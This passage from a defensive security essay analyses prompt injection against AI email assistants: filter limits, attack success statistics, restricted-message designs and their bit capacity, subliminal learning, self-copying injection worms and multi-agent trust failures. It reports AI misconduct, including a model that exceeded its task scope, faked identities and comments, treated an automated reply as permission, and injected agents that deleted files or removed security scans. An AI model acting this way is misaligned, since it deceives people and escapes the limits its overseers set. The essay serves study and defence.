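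These percentages count the cases in which a search eventually found a working attack, not the share of hostile emails that would succeed. The automated attacker could also see the classifiers' confidence scores, which a stranger writing to an inbox normally can't. But secrecy offered limited protection. One of the hidden tests failed in 76% of cases against an attacker who knew nothing about it, and in 95% against one who knew its design. In a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario, even with limited feedback.

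The classifiers often failed because the successful messages looked like ordinary office text that didn't appear harmful or openly contradict the user's request. A stricter classifier would catch more of them but would also block more honest mail. Combining several classifiers didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against careless or unsophisticated attackers.

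### Having another model rewrite the message

None of the 12 defences rewrites messages, so the study provides no direct evidence about the fourth method. OpenClaw recommends a version of that method, in which an agent without tools summarises untrusted content and passes the summary to the main agent. The email assistant already works this way.

Rewriting makes an attack harder because the attacker no longer chooses the exact words the main agent reads. However, the rewriting model has to read the hostile text and may follow instructions in it. Even if it doesn't, a faithful summary preserves the meaning, including a false account number. A second rewriting model might stop an attack that the first one missed, but it would have no better way to check which account belongs to the supplier.

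### From one attempt to a hundred

How much a filter has to catch depends on how often the model behind it would follow a hostile instruction. If each attempt by an attacker succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Anthropic reports a single-attempt success rate of about 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%, noticeably more than the measured 5–6%.

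Rounding could explain that gap, since "about 0.1%" might mean 0.05% to 0.15%, which would give 4.9% to 13.9% after 100 attempts. Other models show the same pattern too clearly for rounding to explain it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The last column uses the formula above.

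| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The measured rates are lower probably because some test cases are much easier to attack than others. Suppose 92% of cases are immune and each attempt on the other 8% has a 1.25% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but after 100 attempts per case the attacker succeeds in only 5.7% of cases, because most of the attempts went to immune cases. An attacker who learns from each failure raises the rate, but in these tests the differences between cases seem to have mattered more.

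That is somewhat reassuring for the owner of one inbox, but it doesn't help against bulk email. If an attacker sends one message to each of 100,000 assistants and 0.2% of the messages work, the attacker can expect 200 successes, however they are distributed. Ordinary bulk mail would probably succeed less often than the attacks in a benchmark, which testers select for strength.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. TechFeed reports that the benchmark used for Opus 5 has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and that it replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored nearly as well as possible, so the figures for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 are not directly comparable. OpenClaw cites a public contest with 272,000 attacks in which Opus 4.5 failed only 0.5% of the time, about a tenth of the rate in the table. The contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful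 action and hid it from the user.

An attack's chance of success also depends on the kind of work the model is doing. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

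### LivePI: a working assistant on a real machine

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw in conditions closer to everyday use, on a real virtual machine with working test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The benchmark has 169 attack cases across seven channels, with goals that include stealing a summary of the inbox and transferring cryptocurrency. An attack counts only if the hostile content influenced the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

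Across five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, between 10.7% and 29.6% of the 169 attacks succeeded. The 15 attacks sent through group chats succeeded against every model and made up 15 of the 18 successes against the most resistant one. The agent trusted unverified people in shared chats too much. Better detection of suspicious wording would not fully fix this, because a request from an unauthorized person can be worded exactly like one from an authorized person.

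The researchers then combined a text filter with a check on every tool call before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the combination intercepted every tested attack that would otherwise have succeeded, by blocking the call or sending it to a person for review. On harmless work, it interrupted 1% of 899 tool calls. The researchers caution that they tailored the defence to their benchmark and that the result is not a general safety claim. It is also weak evidence about filtering alone, because the second check examines what the agent is about to do.

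### Does a very low failure rate count as solved?

Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" in a post that Willison (2026) quoted. According to ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, he added that the attack success rate falls to "~0" when the model is combined with injection detectors and Claude Code's auto mode. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's tests of the model as a browser agent, in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios.

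Alderson, a software blogger, disputes another of Cherny's claims, that Anthropic has "largely solved the threat of prompt injection in practice". He argues that a security fix must work every time, and that nobody would accept a 99.99% effective fix for SQL injection, an old database weakness. He estimates from the Opus 5 figures that an attacker would need about 500 attempts on average. He compares this with attacks on the AES encryption standard that needed hundreds of millions of measurements and still led manufacturers to change their products.

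The browser result is impressive, but zero failures in 129 scenarios doesn't establish a failure rate of zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets online, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Attackers also look for situations that a test left out.

Cherny and Alderson are partly answering different questions. Cherny describes how often attacks succeed against a product with several layers of defence. Alderson accepts that no whole system is perfectly secure, but expects each fix for a known flaw to be complete. At a success rate of 0.2%, an inbox that receives one serious attempt a month would be compromised about once in 42 years on average. An inbox that receives 100 a day would be compromised about once every five days. The owner of the first inbox could reasonably call the problem solved in practice, but the owner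 of the second could not.

Alderson's standard is the right one for a component that has to stop a payment on its own. But the comparison with SQL injection is limited, because David C doubts that language models allow the complete fix that databases did. If he is right, no filter can meet Alderson's standard, and any complete control has to act on something other than the meaning of the text. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective", and Microsoft advises developers to design systems assuming that some attacks will succeed.

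### A fluent and false summary

These success rates measure whether an attacker can make a model do something. A summary can also cause harm without containing an instruction, a link or a suspicious phrase. For example, Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that companies hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons telling a user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. A filter could look for the hidden instruction, but if the assistant later recommended one of these companies, the recommendation could read just like an honest one.

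In the email assistant, the summary might read, "The supplier's invoice for €1,200 is due on Friday, payable to the account ending 4471." Suppose that sentence is true in one case and false in another. A filter that checks only the text receives the same characters both times, so it cannot tell the two cases apart. However intelligent the filter is, it must either deliver the false summary or block the true one.

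The filter needs information from outside the summary. An ordinary program could check that the account number also appears in the original email, which would catch a number the quarantined model had invented. It would not catch a fraudulent number the attacker had put in the email, or a warning the summary had omitted. Another model could look for omissions, but it would have to read the whole email, including any hidden instruction that had misled the first model.

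## How much harm fits into a restricted message

A developer can let the quarantined model send only restricted messages, rather than filtering its sentences. Each message must be one of a fixed set of values, such as yes or no, a date or a category. Ordinary code discards anything else, so an attacker can't get an extra word through, however cleverly they write the email.

Willison allows restricted messages as an exception in his dual-model pattern, and FIDES offers them as an option. *Twin Agent* (2026) treats them as an extension of strict separation like Willison's.

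### Four data types and three tasks

In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built agents in which a quarantined model can pass the privileged model only integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. They argue that an instruction needs free text, which none of these types can hold. Any free text the task still requires, such as the description of a meeting, goes into a variable that the privileged model can't read.

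They chose three tasks that the dual-model pattern can't handle, because the agent has to act on what a stranger wrote:

- A shopping agent chooses a product partly by its reviews. The quarantined model turns each review into two numbers, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model works from the median of each.
- A scheduling agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's replies into time slots from a fixed list.
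- A bug-fixing agent repairs software after reading a public bug report. The quarantined model returns the type of bug and the files and line numbers where it probably lies.

The first version of the paper gives these results:

| Task | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Attacks that succeeded, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
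| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The restriction did not noticeably reduce the agent's performance in shopping and scheduling, where a few numbers or time slots convey nearly everything it needs. Bug reports explain in prose what goes wrong and why, and without that prose the agent fixed fewer than a third as many bugs.

In a revised version, another model uses the restricted report to write three repair plans. A judge that has read the original report then returns only the number of the best plan. The protected agent fixed 45.0% of the bugs, compared with 68.3% for an unprotected one. The relative loss from protection fell from about 71% to 34%, but the redesign may not account for all of that improvement, because the unprotected score also rose between versions.

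The zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because the attacks asked for things that the permitted values can't describe, such as creating a stray file or emailing out the user's calendar entries. An attacker who knew the design would make a smaller request that fits those values. For example, a hijacked quarantined model could falsely report that the bug is in the lines that check passwords, leaving the privileged agent to change them. Jacob and colleagues exclude deception from their guarantee. In their example, someone floods a social media site with negative posts about a stock to mislead a trading agent that follows the site.

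Taking the median gives the shopping agent some protection even against deception. If a product has five reviews, an attacker needs to control three of them to set the median freely. The email assistant can't protect itself this way because an invoice usually has only one source.

### A vendor's guessing game

Archestra, which sells security software for agents, has built restricted messages into its product. *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern* (Iskhakov, 2025) compares the method to the children's game Guess Who?, in which players identify a hidden character by asking yes-or-no questions. The main agent, which can't see the untrusted text, sends the quarantined model a question with numbered answers, receives a number, and repeats this until it has enough information to act. When this fails, the software prompts the user to decide.

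In Iskhakov's example, a GitHub issue report contains a hidden instruction to publish the user's secret keys. The main agent asks whether the report contains a request, what type of request it is, whether it mentions specific files and whether it is urgent. It learns that somebody wants a non-urgent change to the documentation, but it never reads the hidden instruction. Iskhakov says that failures are rare in practice but gives no figures.

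He also claims that the hidden instruction is "unable to influence any decisions", which is too strong. The quarantined model has read the instruction, and if it obeys, it can return whichever number suits the attacker. For instance, it could describe a typo as an urgent security problem.

In *The dual-LLM pattern in 200 words*, a shorter account from the same company, Chi harshly criticises products in which a second model summarises untrusted text and pastes the summary into the main agent's context, as the email assistant does. Yet Chi's examples of permitted answers include "a short string slot", and a short string is free text. It can hold an attacker's account number, and a slightly longer one can hold an instruction. A developer can close this gap by keeping the string in a variable the main agent never reads, or by accepting it only if it is on a list of allowed values.

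Chi acknowledges that the method takes extra time and computing, and that a loop of fixed questions is more rigid than free conversation.

### How many bits get through

If the danger is a stolen secret, it helps to measure how much information the messages can carry. One bit is enough to answer a single yes-or-no question. Suppose each message must be one of N values and the quarantined model sends k messages. It can produce Nᵏ different sequences, so somebody who sees them all can tell apart at most Nᵏ different secrets. In bits, the capacity is

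log₂(Nᵏ) = k log₂ N.

A message limited to three values, such as "approved", "rejected" and "unsure", carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so 20 messages carry at most about 32 bits. Sending a 128-bit encryption key takes 81 such messages, because 3⁸⁰ is smaller than 2¹²⁸ and 3⁸¹ is larger. A single 600-character summary written in an alphabet of 64 symbols can carry 600 × log₂ 64 = 3,600 bits, enough for 28 such keys.

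Many valuable secrets are much shorter than a key. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so nine answers with three options each are enough to send it (3⁹ = 19,683). One answer can reveal whether a company has agreed to a takeover. A limit that protects a key may therefore fail to keep the takeover secret.

The bound also assumes that an observer learns nothing except the values. If the model may stay silent, silence acts as a fourth value, and each opportunity to answer carries two bits. Timing can add more. If an observer can tell in which second of a minute an answer arrived, each answer has 3 × 60 = 180 distinguishable forms and carries about 7.5 bits, so the key needs only 18 messages. A relay can remove both sources of extra information by releasing every answer at a fixed time and sending a default value if the model provides none.

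Data types can also have a large hidden capacity. An integer with no upper limit can encode a text of any length, and the 3,600 bits of the summary would fit into one number of 1,084 digits. A model that read such a number probably wouldn't decode and obey it, but an accomplice outside could easily decode it. A developer who wants to rely on the bound has to limit the range of every number and the length of every list. Names also have to come from a fixed list, since OpenAI's agents used directory names as messages.

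If the model holds H bits of secrets, the messages can reveal at most H bits or k log₂ N bits, whichever is smaller. H is effectively zero for a model that has read only the attacker's own email.

### One false "approved"

Very little information may be enough to trigger a harmful action. Suppose the quarantined model reads an invoice and answers "approved", "rejected" or "unsure", and the main agent pays every approved invoice. If the quarantined model is hijacked, it can get a fraudster's €50,000 invoice paid by answering "approved". Removing "unsure" from the list would reduce the capacity of each answer from 1.58 bits to 1 bit but leave the possible loss unchanged.

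A better measure here is the largest loss that any permitted value can cause. As before, M is the set of possible messages and a(m) is the main agent's response to message m. If L gives the loss from an action, the worst case is

W = max L(a(m)), taken over every m in M.

To find the worst case, a developer asks what the main agent would do if each value on the list were false, and takes the largest loss. This takes a few minutes for three values, but with 600 characters of free text, M has up to 2³⁶⁰⁰ members, too many for anyone to check. The best argument for restricted messages may be that they let somebody find out how large the worst case is, even when they don't make it small. The calculation is most reliable if ordinary code turns each value into an action, because a model might respond to the same value in different ways.

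The loss has to include harm from doing nothing. A false "rejected" leaves a real supplier unpaid. Restricting the message can also limit what an honest model reports, since it can't warn of fraud if the list has no value for that. A sensible list therefore includes a value that sends the original email to a person.

W is a pessimistic measure for honest mistakes, since most of them won't be the most harmful one possible. It suits a hijack much better, because the attacker chooses the value. An attacker can also send several false messages. If the losses add up, k false messages can cause a total loss of up to k × W, unless a separate rule limits the total.

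### Both measures on one email

Suppose the developer of the email assistant replaces the two-sentence summary with four fields:

- the kind of email: meeting, invoice, both or neither;
- a new meeting time, which is one of 45 slots in the working week or "none";
- one of 30 approved suppliers, or "none";
- an amount in whole euros from 0 to 1,500.

These fields allow 4 × 46 × 31 × 1,501 ≈ 8.6 million different messages, so each message carries at most about 23 bits. The table compares these fields with free text and two shorter lists, assuming the main agent pays only the supplier named in the third field.

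| What the main agent receives | Most it can carry | Worst result of one false message |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of 600 characters | 3,600 bits | Anything the main agent's tools allow |
| The four fields | 23 bits | €1,500 to the wrong approved supplier and a missed meeting |
| "Approved", "rejected" or "unsure", for invoices up to €50,000 | 1.58 bits | €50,000 to a fraudster |
| "Meeting", "invoice" or "other", used only for filing | 1.58 bits | An invoice that nobody sees in time |

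The two shortest lists have the same capacity but very different worst cases. The four fields carry more than 14 times as much information as the approval, yet put only 3% as much money at risk. A developer who shortens a message without checking what the reader does with each value could easily make the system more dangerous.

The four fields can express the move to Thursday at ten and the €1,200 invoice, but not the invoice's due date. They would fail for a new supplier, an invoice of €1,800 or a change of venue, so a person would have to handle those emails.

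If the quarantined model also reads earlier messages in the thread, and one of them contains a 128-bit key, a hijacked model could send the key to the main agent in six restricted messages. The key would still have to get from the main agent to the attacker. But the supplier sees which meeting time the main agent accepts, so the hijacked model could leak about 5.5 bits per email through the slot it chooses.

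### Low-bandwidth oracles

The literature on oracles proposed the same remedy, but for the danger of a superintelligent system with its own aim. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017; also titled *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*) proposes a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose its answer from a list its designers believe to be safe. In the most extreme version, the oracle can answer only one question, with yes or no.

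When the designers want more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. This limit may be reasonable if the danger is an elaborate argument for releasing the oracle. It doesn't work for invoices, because the shortest dangerous message is the word "approved". Checking each permitted answer is the stronger safeguard, and it amounts to calculating W.

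Answers that are safe separately may become dangerous in combination. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. Each oracle would have only 32 permitted answers, but together they could produce 1,024 combinations that nobody had checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend verifying and rewarding the first answer before asking for the second. If the designers can't judge half an answer on its own, the two oracles could collude.

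A single oracle might also spread a dangerous message over several answers, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require that it maximize only the reward for its next answer. Closing the email assistant's session after every summary is a weaker safeguard. It erases the quarantined model's memory, but separate sessions of the same model might arrive at the same plan without communicating. Verification is easier to apply to the email assistant, since the developer can confirm one invoice before the assistant acts on the next message from the same sender.

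An oracle's answer can also make itself true. If an oracle names the stock that will rise most, investors may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated this effect with a company that would otherwise have made a profit of 6 but makes 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicts 6. They recommend asking questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had not answered. A quarantined model that rates suppliers could have the same effect. If it calls a supplier unreliable, the main agent may delay payment, and the supplier may then deliver late.

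### Numbers that changed a model

A message can also change its reader permanently if the reader is a model in training. Cloud and colleagues reported an odd case of this in 2025, which they named subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with publicly available models:

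1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal, such as owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers.
3. A "student", which is the same model without the instruction about owls, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal and compare it with a control student, which trained on numbers from a model with no special preference.

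The student often picks up the teacher's preference, although it has seen only numbers. The same happens with preferences unrelated to animals. In one test with a Qwen model, when asked a question about politicians, the control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of a teacher that favoured him did so in about 78%.

This result is consistent with the capacity bound, although it may seem to undermine restricted messages because integers are among the types that Jacob and colleagues permit. The filter restricted the type of message but still let through a very large amount of information in total. Each answer contains up to ten numbers from 0 to 999, which can carry about 100 bits, so 10,000 answers can carry about a million bits.

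Capacity is still a poor predictor of how strong the effect is. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected the effect to weaken when they limited the teacher to single digits, which carry a third as many bits, but it grew stronger. A filter would also have had little to detect. A simple classifier they trained to distinguish the teacher's numbers from the control's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

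Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning happens. Cloud and colleagues found it only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in one of their three models, Ministral. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and it usually depended on using the same background instructions in training and testing. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with matching instructions and 13% with no instructions, compared with 9% before training.

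Later results make the effect look less fragile. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it in a small model without LoRA, and also between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, though it was usually much weaker there. Among the students that beat every control, the median increase in the probability of naming the target animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, but only 0.8 points when their starting weights and training data order differed.

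Tang and colleagues then replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, keeping only how often each number appeared. In their small Pythia models, 40–92% of the effect survived, so shuffling the numbers would not reliably remove it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related preferences often increased more than the teacher's own preference. Its tests included Llama 3.1, in which Nief and colleagues had found no effect.

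Preferences for animals are harmless, but *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the original study, reports that more worrying behaviour was also transferred through number sequences. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student did so for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. Another teacher cheated at computer chess, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model before training. In both cases, the students learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens at each step. These probabilities contain far more information than the numbers alone, and a relay for finished messages wouldn't forward them.

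The email assistant's main agent reads restricted messages but doesn't train on them, so these results don't suggest that a few numbers could change its behaviour. The risk would arise if its developer saved thousands of the quarantined model's answers and used them to train the main agent, especially if the two models came from the same base model. An outsider would probably have to hijack a large share of those answers to have much effect, but an unwanted trait in the quarantined model could affect all of them. The developer can avoid this risk by leaving the answers out of the training data.

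## What the reader does with the message

A false "approved" does no damage until someone or something acts on it, so the worst-case loss from a message depends on which reader the relay delivers it to.

| Reader | What it can do after reading | What can stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent | Anything its tools allow, including sending the message on | Limits on its tools, rules that software checks before each call, a person's approval |
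| An ordinary program | Only what its code provides for, but at once and every time | Checks on the format and origin of its input, limits on its access |
| A person | Anything they are entitled to do, inside the system or outside it | What they already know, their colleagues, the procedures of a bank or employer |

### Agents that go by the label

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how much an agent's choice between conflicting reports depends on who seems to have sent them. In its benchmark, TrustFork, an orchestrator (the equivalent of the main agent) assigns work to four sub-agents. One of them has a harmful goal, such as following an instruction planted in a web page, and the other three serve the user.

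The orchestrator sees a label for each sub-agent. Depending on the task, the label shows the model's name, whether it is a top or a cheaper version, or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. In some tasks, the researchers gave the sub-agents false labels.

Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, the orchestrator stuck with the harmful sub-agent in an average of 72.0% of cases where another sub-agent had contradicted it. The rate was at least 48.0% in every combination. Labels also affected which answers the orchestrator received. It obtained the harmful answer in 25.9% of tasks with truthful family labels and in 74.6% with reversed labels.

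The 72.0% covers only runs in which a contradiction reached the orchestrator, so it is not a rate of harm. When the orchestrator could choose how many sub-agents to consult, no contradiction appeared in 73.2% of tasks. Kimi-K3 followed the contradicted sub-agent 92.0% of the time and still had the lowest harm score of all 16 combinations. Labels also had a smaller effect on the final outcome. Reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks in which the harmful answer determined the action from 18.1% to 25.3%. In the paper's worked examples, the set of models changes along with the label, so the label may not explain all of the difference there.

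Mao and colleagues then tried three defences on one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, in three kinds of agent software, and none reliably reduced the harm left at the end. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements but slightly raised the final harm score in two of the three. Proving that the labels were genuine raised that score in all three, in one case from 17.6 to 24.1, probably because a proven label is more convincing. Forcing a check before any change helped in two of the three. In the third, OpenClaw, the software passed a safer answer to the orchestrator in only 20.0% of tasks, so the check often had no safer answer to use.

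The email assistant has only one sub-agent, so its main agent has no labels to choose between, but the result about proof applies better. A developer might have the quarantined model's software sign each summary so that the main agent knows where it came from. The signature would stop outsiders from inserting their own summaries. But a false summary from a hijacked model would have an equally valid signature, which might make the main agent more likely to believe it. It would be safer to label the summary with the origin of its content, a stranger's email, as FIDES does.

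### Messages that ask to be passed on

An agent that can write to other agents is itself a relay. An attacker can exploit this with a message that contains instructions to do something harmful and then forward the message, so that it could spread from agent to agent like a computer worm.

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built such a message and named it Morris-II after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. They targeted email assistants that search stored mail for relevant material before writing. A hostile email can sit in the store until a search retrieves it. The assistant then leaks the user's data and puts the message where other assistants will retrieve it.

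The security company Radware later found a related flaw in ChatGPT's connections to outside apps that could let an attack spread like a worm, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. OpenAI patched it on 16 December 2025.

OpenAI published its own finding on 25 September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes how GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trains to attack its other models, found messages that made an agent carry out a harmful task and copy the message into emails, files and Slack posts. In one case the agent first deleted a folder of reports, and in another it removed a security scan from a software build script.

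GPT-Red was searching for messages like these. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI had added the goal of making the target repeat the injection where others could read it. The finding is good evidence that a determined search can produce a self-copying message for GPT-5.5 and for a research version of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, but it is no evidence that such messages arise by accident. Each published example also ends after one agent makes a copy in a simulation, so OpenAI didn't measure how far a message would travel.

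### How far a message spreads

A simple model from the study of epidemics gives a rough answer. Suppose each affected agent forwards the message to k others, and each of those obeys it and forwards it again with probability p. Then one affected agent affects, on average,

R = kp

others. If R is below 1, the expected total, counting the first agent, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

With k = 5 and p = 0.1, R is 0.5 and the message affects about two agents in all. With p = 0.3, R is 1.5, and the expected number of newly affected agents grows by half at every step, reaching about 58 at the tenth. Even then, the spread dies out in about 32% of cases, including the roughly 17% (0.7⁵) in which all five of the first agent's recipients ignore the message. The model assumes a large supply of agents that haven't seen the message yet.

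The value of p depends on the model and on the message. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested how well Morris-II spread among email assistants, but models have changed a great deal since. Results for ordinary prompt injection show how much p could vary among newer models. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* gives 13% for human attackers. These attackers could refine their messages after each response, whereas a worm's recipients all get what the last agent copied, so neither figure is a value of p.

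Results for a single technique are a better guide. It fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. If a self-copying message did equally well and k were 5, moving every agent to the newer model would cut R from over 4.75 to under 0.5. Moving most of them might not be enough, because if p is 0.95 for the old model and 0.1 for the new one, R passes 1 when more than about 12% of the agents still run the old model.

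A self-copying message should have a lower p than an ordinary injection, because the agent must reproduce it well enough for it to work again. But the average p can understate the risk. An average of 0.1 might mean that one message in ten works on nearly every agent with the same model. An attacker who can test messages in advance will send that one, for which R is close to 5.

OpenAI is trying to lower p by including self-copying messages in the training of future models. A developer who uses somebody else's model has more control over k.

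| Rule on forwarding | k | p | R | Expected total affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent writes to five others | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | Keeps growing |
| Each agent may write to two others | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Each agent may only answer the sender | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

If each message reaches only one reader (k = 1), R can't exceed 1, even if the model passes on every message. Shared storage raises k. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board in OpenAI's package store. If all of them read a self-copying entry, the chance that each one passes it on (p) would have to stay below about 0.08% to keep R under 1. A stored message also keeps reaching new readers until somebody deletes it.

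In the email assistant, a self-copying message spreads only if the quarantined model copies it into the summary and the main agent then copies it into something another agent will read. If each does so with probability 0.3, both do so with probability 0.09. Cross recommends always checking one agent's raw output against a fixed structure before passing it into another's prompt, and this check can stop the copying altogether. The four fields described earlier carry at most 23 bits, or about three characters of ordinary text, so a hostile message can't fit into them.

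Limits on authority reduce the damage at each agent, which is separate from how far the message spreads. If every affected agent can lose at most €1,500 and R is 0.5, the expected loss is at most €3,000. Removing the payment tool prevents that loss but leaves R at 0.5, so the message still spreads and disrupts calendars or leaks data. Blocking every way of writing to other agents stops the spread but leaves the first agent's €1,500 at risk.

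### Programs that inherit a decision

An ordinary program can't be persuaded. If it reads only an amount and an account number, it ignores the rest of the message. But it acts on any input its code accepts, and its programmers may have assumed that the input came from a trusted source.

Coding agents are a clear example because other software on the same machine reads the files they write. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) covers research by the company Pillar Security into what happens when a component outside the sandbox reads a coding agent's output. NVIDIA's ban on changing configuration files addresses the same danger.

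Elad Meged of Novee Security, which automates security testing, studied systems that run several steps in sequence. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes his tests of coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own code repositories. Typically, a stranger proposes a change to a project and describes a bug. The agent takes commands from the description, the software around the agent approves them as safe, and another step publishes the output on a public page.

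Meged recovered secrets from Anthropic's system this way. In Google's case, a restriction set by the operator was not in force when the command ran, and the resulting security notice has the maximum severity, 10.0. In OpenAI's coding tool, steps that share a workspace can treat whatever an earlier step left there as trusted.

Each decision in the first case was reasonable by itself. A command that only reads a file changes nothing, and a bot that answers bug reports is supposed to post its answers in public. The secret got out because the approval covered reading, but the next step published what had been read. Anthropic patched each flaw Meged reported and paid him for it, but he kept finding others in the same part of the design. By the last round, he was recovering secrets without a connection to an outside server or any trace in the logs.

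He recommends checking trust again wherever a later step uses the output, and tracing each path by which an agent's output, or anything else the agent can change, reaches a step with different privileges. His company sells such testing, and a determined expert's success is weak evidence of how often ordinary attackers succeed. Still, three large companies made a similar mistake, which suggests it is easy to make.

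The finding applies almost unchanged to a relay. Suppose the script in the email assistant confirms that a summary has two sentences and no links, and marks it as safe. The summary is safe to display, but if the payment tool later relies on the same mark, it treats a check on formatting as a check on the invoice. The script should therefore mark the summary with what it checked, for example "contains no links", and the payment tool should still check the account number separately.

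### People and invented colleagues

A person can use knowledge that no one put into the system to judge a message, such as the fact that the supplier changed banks last year. But people also judge a claim by who makes it and how many others agree, and a model with internet access can fake both.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw a model attempt this in simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes AISI's tests of the model before its release. The model had a security task with a limited scope, but it attacked software outside that scope. It invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

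Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which puts harmful code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed parts of the local environment, Astra still occasionally completed such an attack.

AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and it warns that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. The percentages describe the model's behavior in that simulation, so they don't measure how often real developers would accept the code. They are more relevant to a model that oversteps its task than to one hijacked by an outsider, since the model chose deception to complete an attack nobody had asked for.

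A relay takes away most of the means Astra used. The quarantined model can't open accounts to fake agreement from a second person. It writes one summary before its session closes, so it can't respond to a reader's doubts or try a new approach when the first one fails. But it has one advantage over a fake account, because the user sees its words inside a product they already trust, with no unfamiliar poster to look up. Figueroa exploited that advantage by getting Gemini to add a false security warning to an email summary.

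People also often read the message too late. In Meged's example, the person responsible for the project reads the exchange the next morning. By then the agent has published the output, so that person can clean up but had no chance to refuse.

### Confirming the exact action

A developer can require a person's approval before the model acts, but this can fail. In AISI's tests, Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

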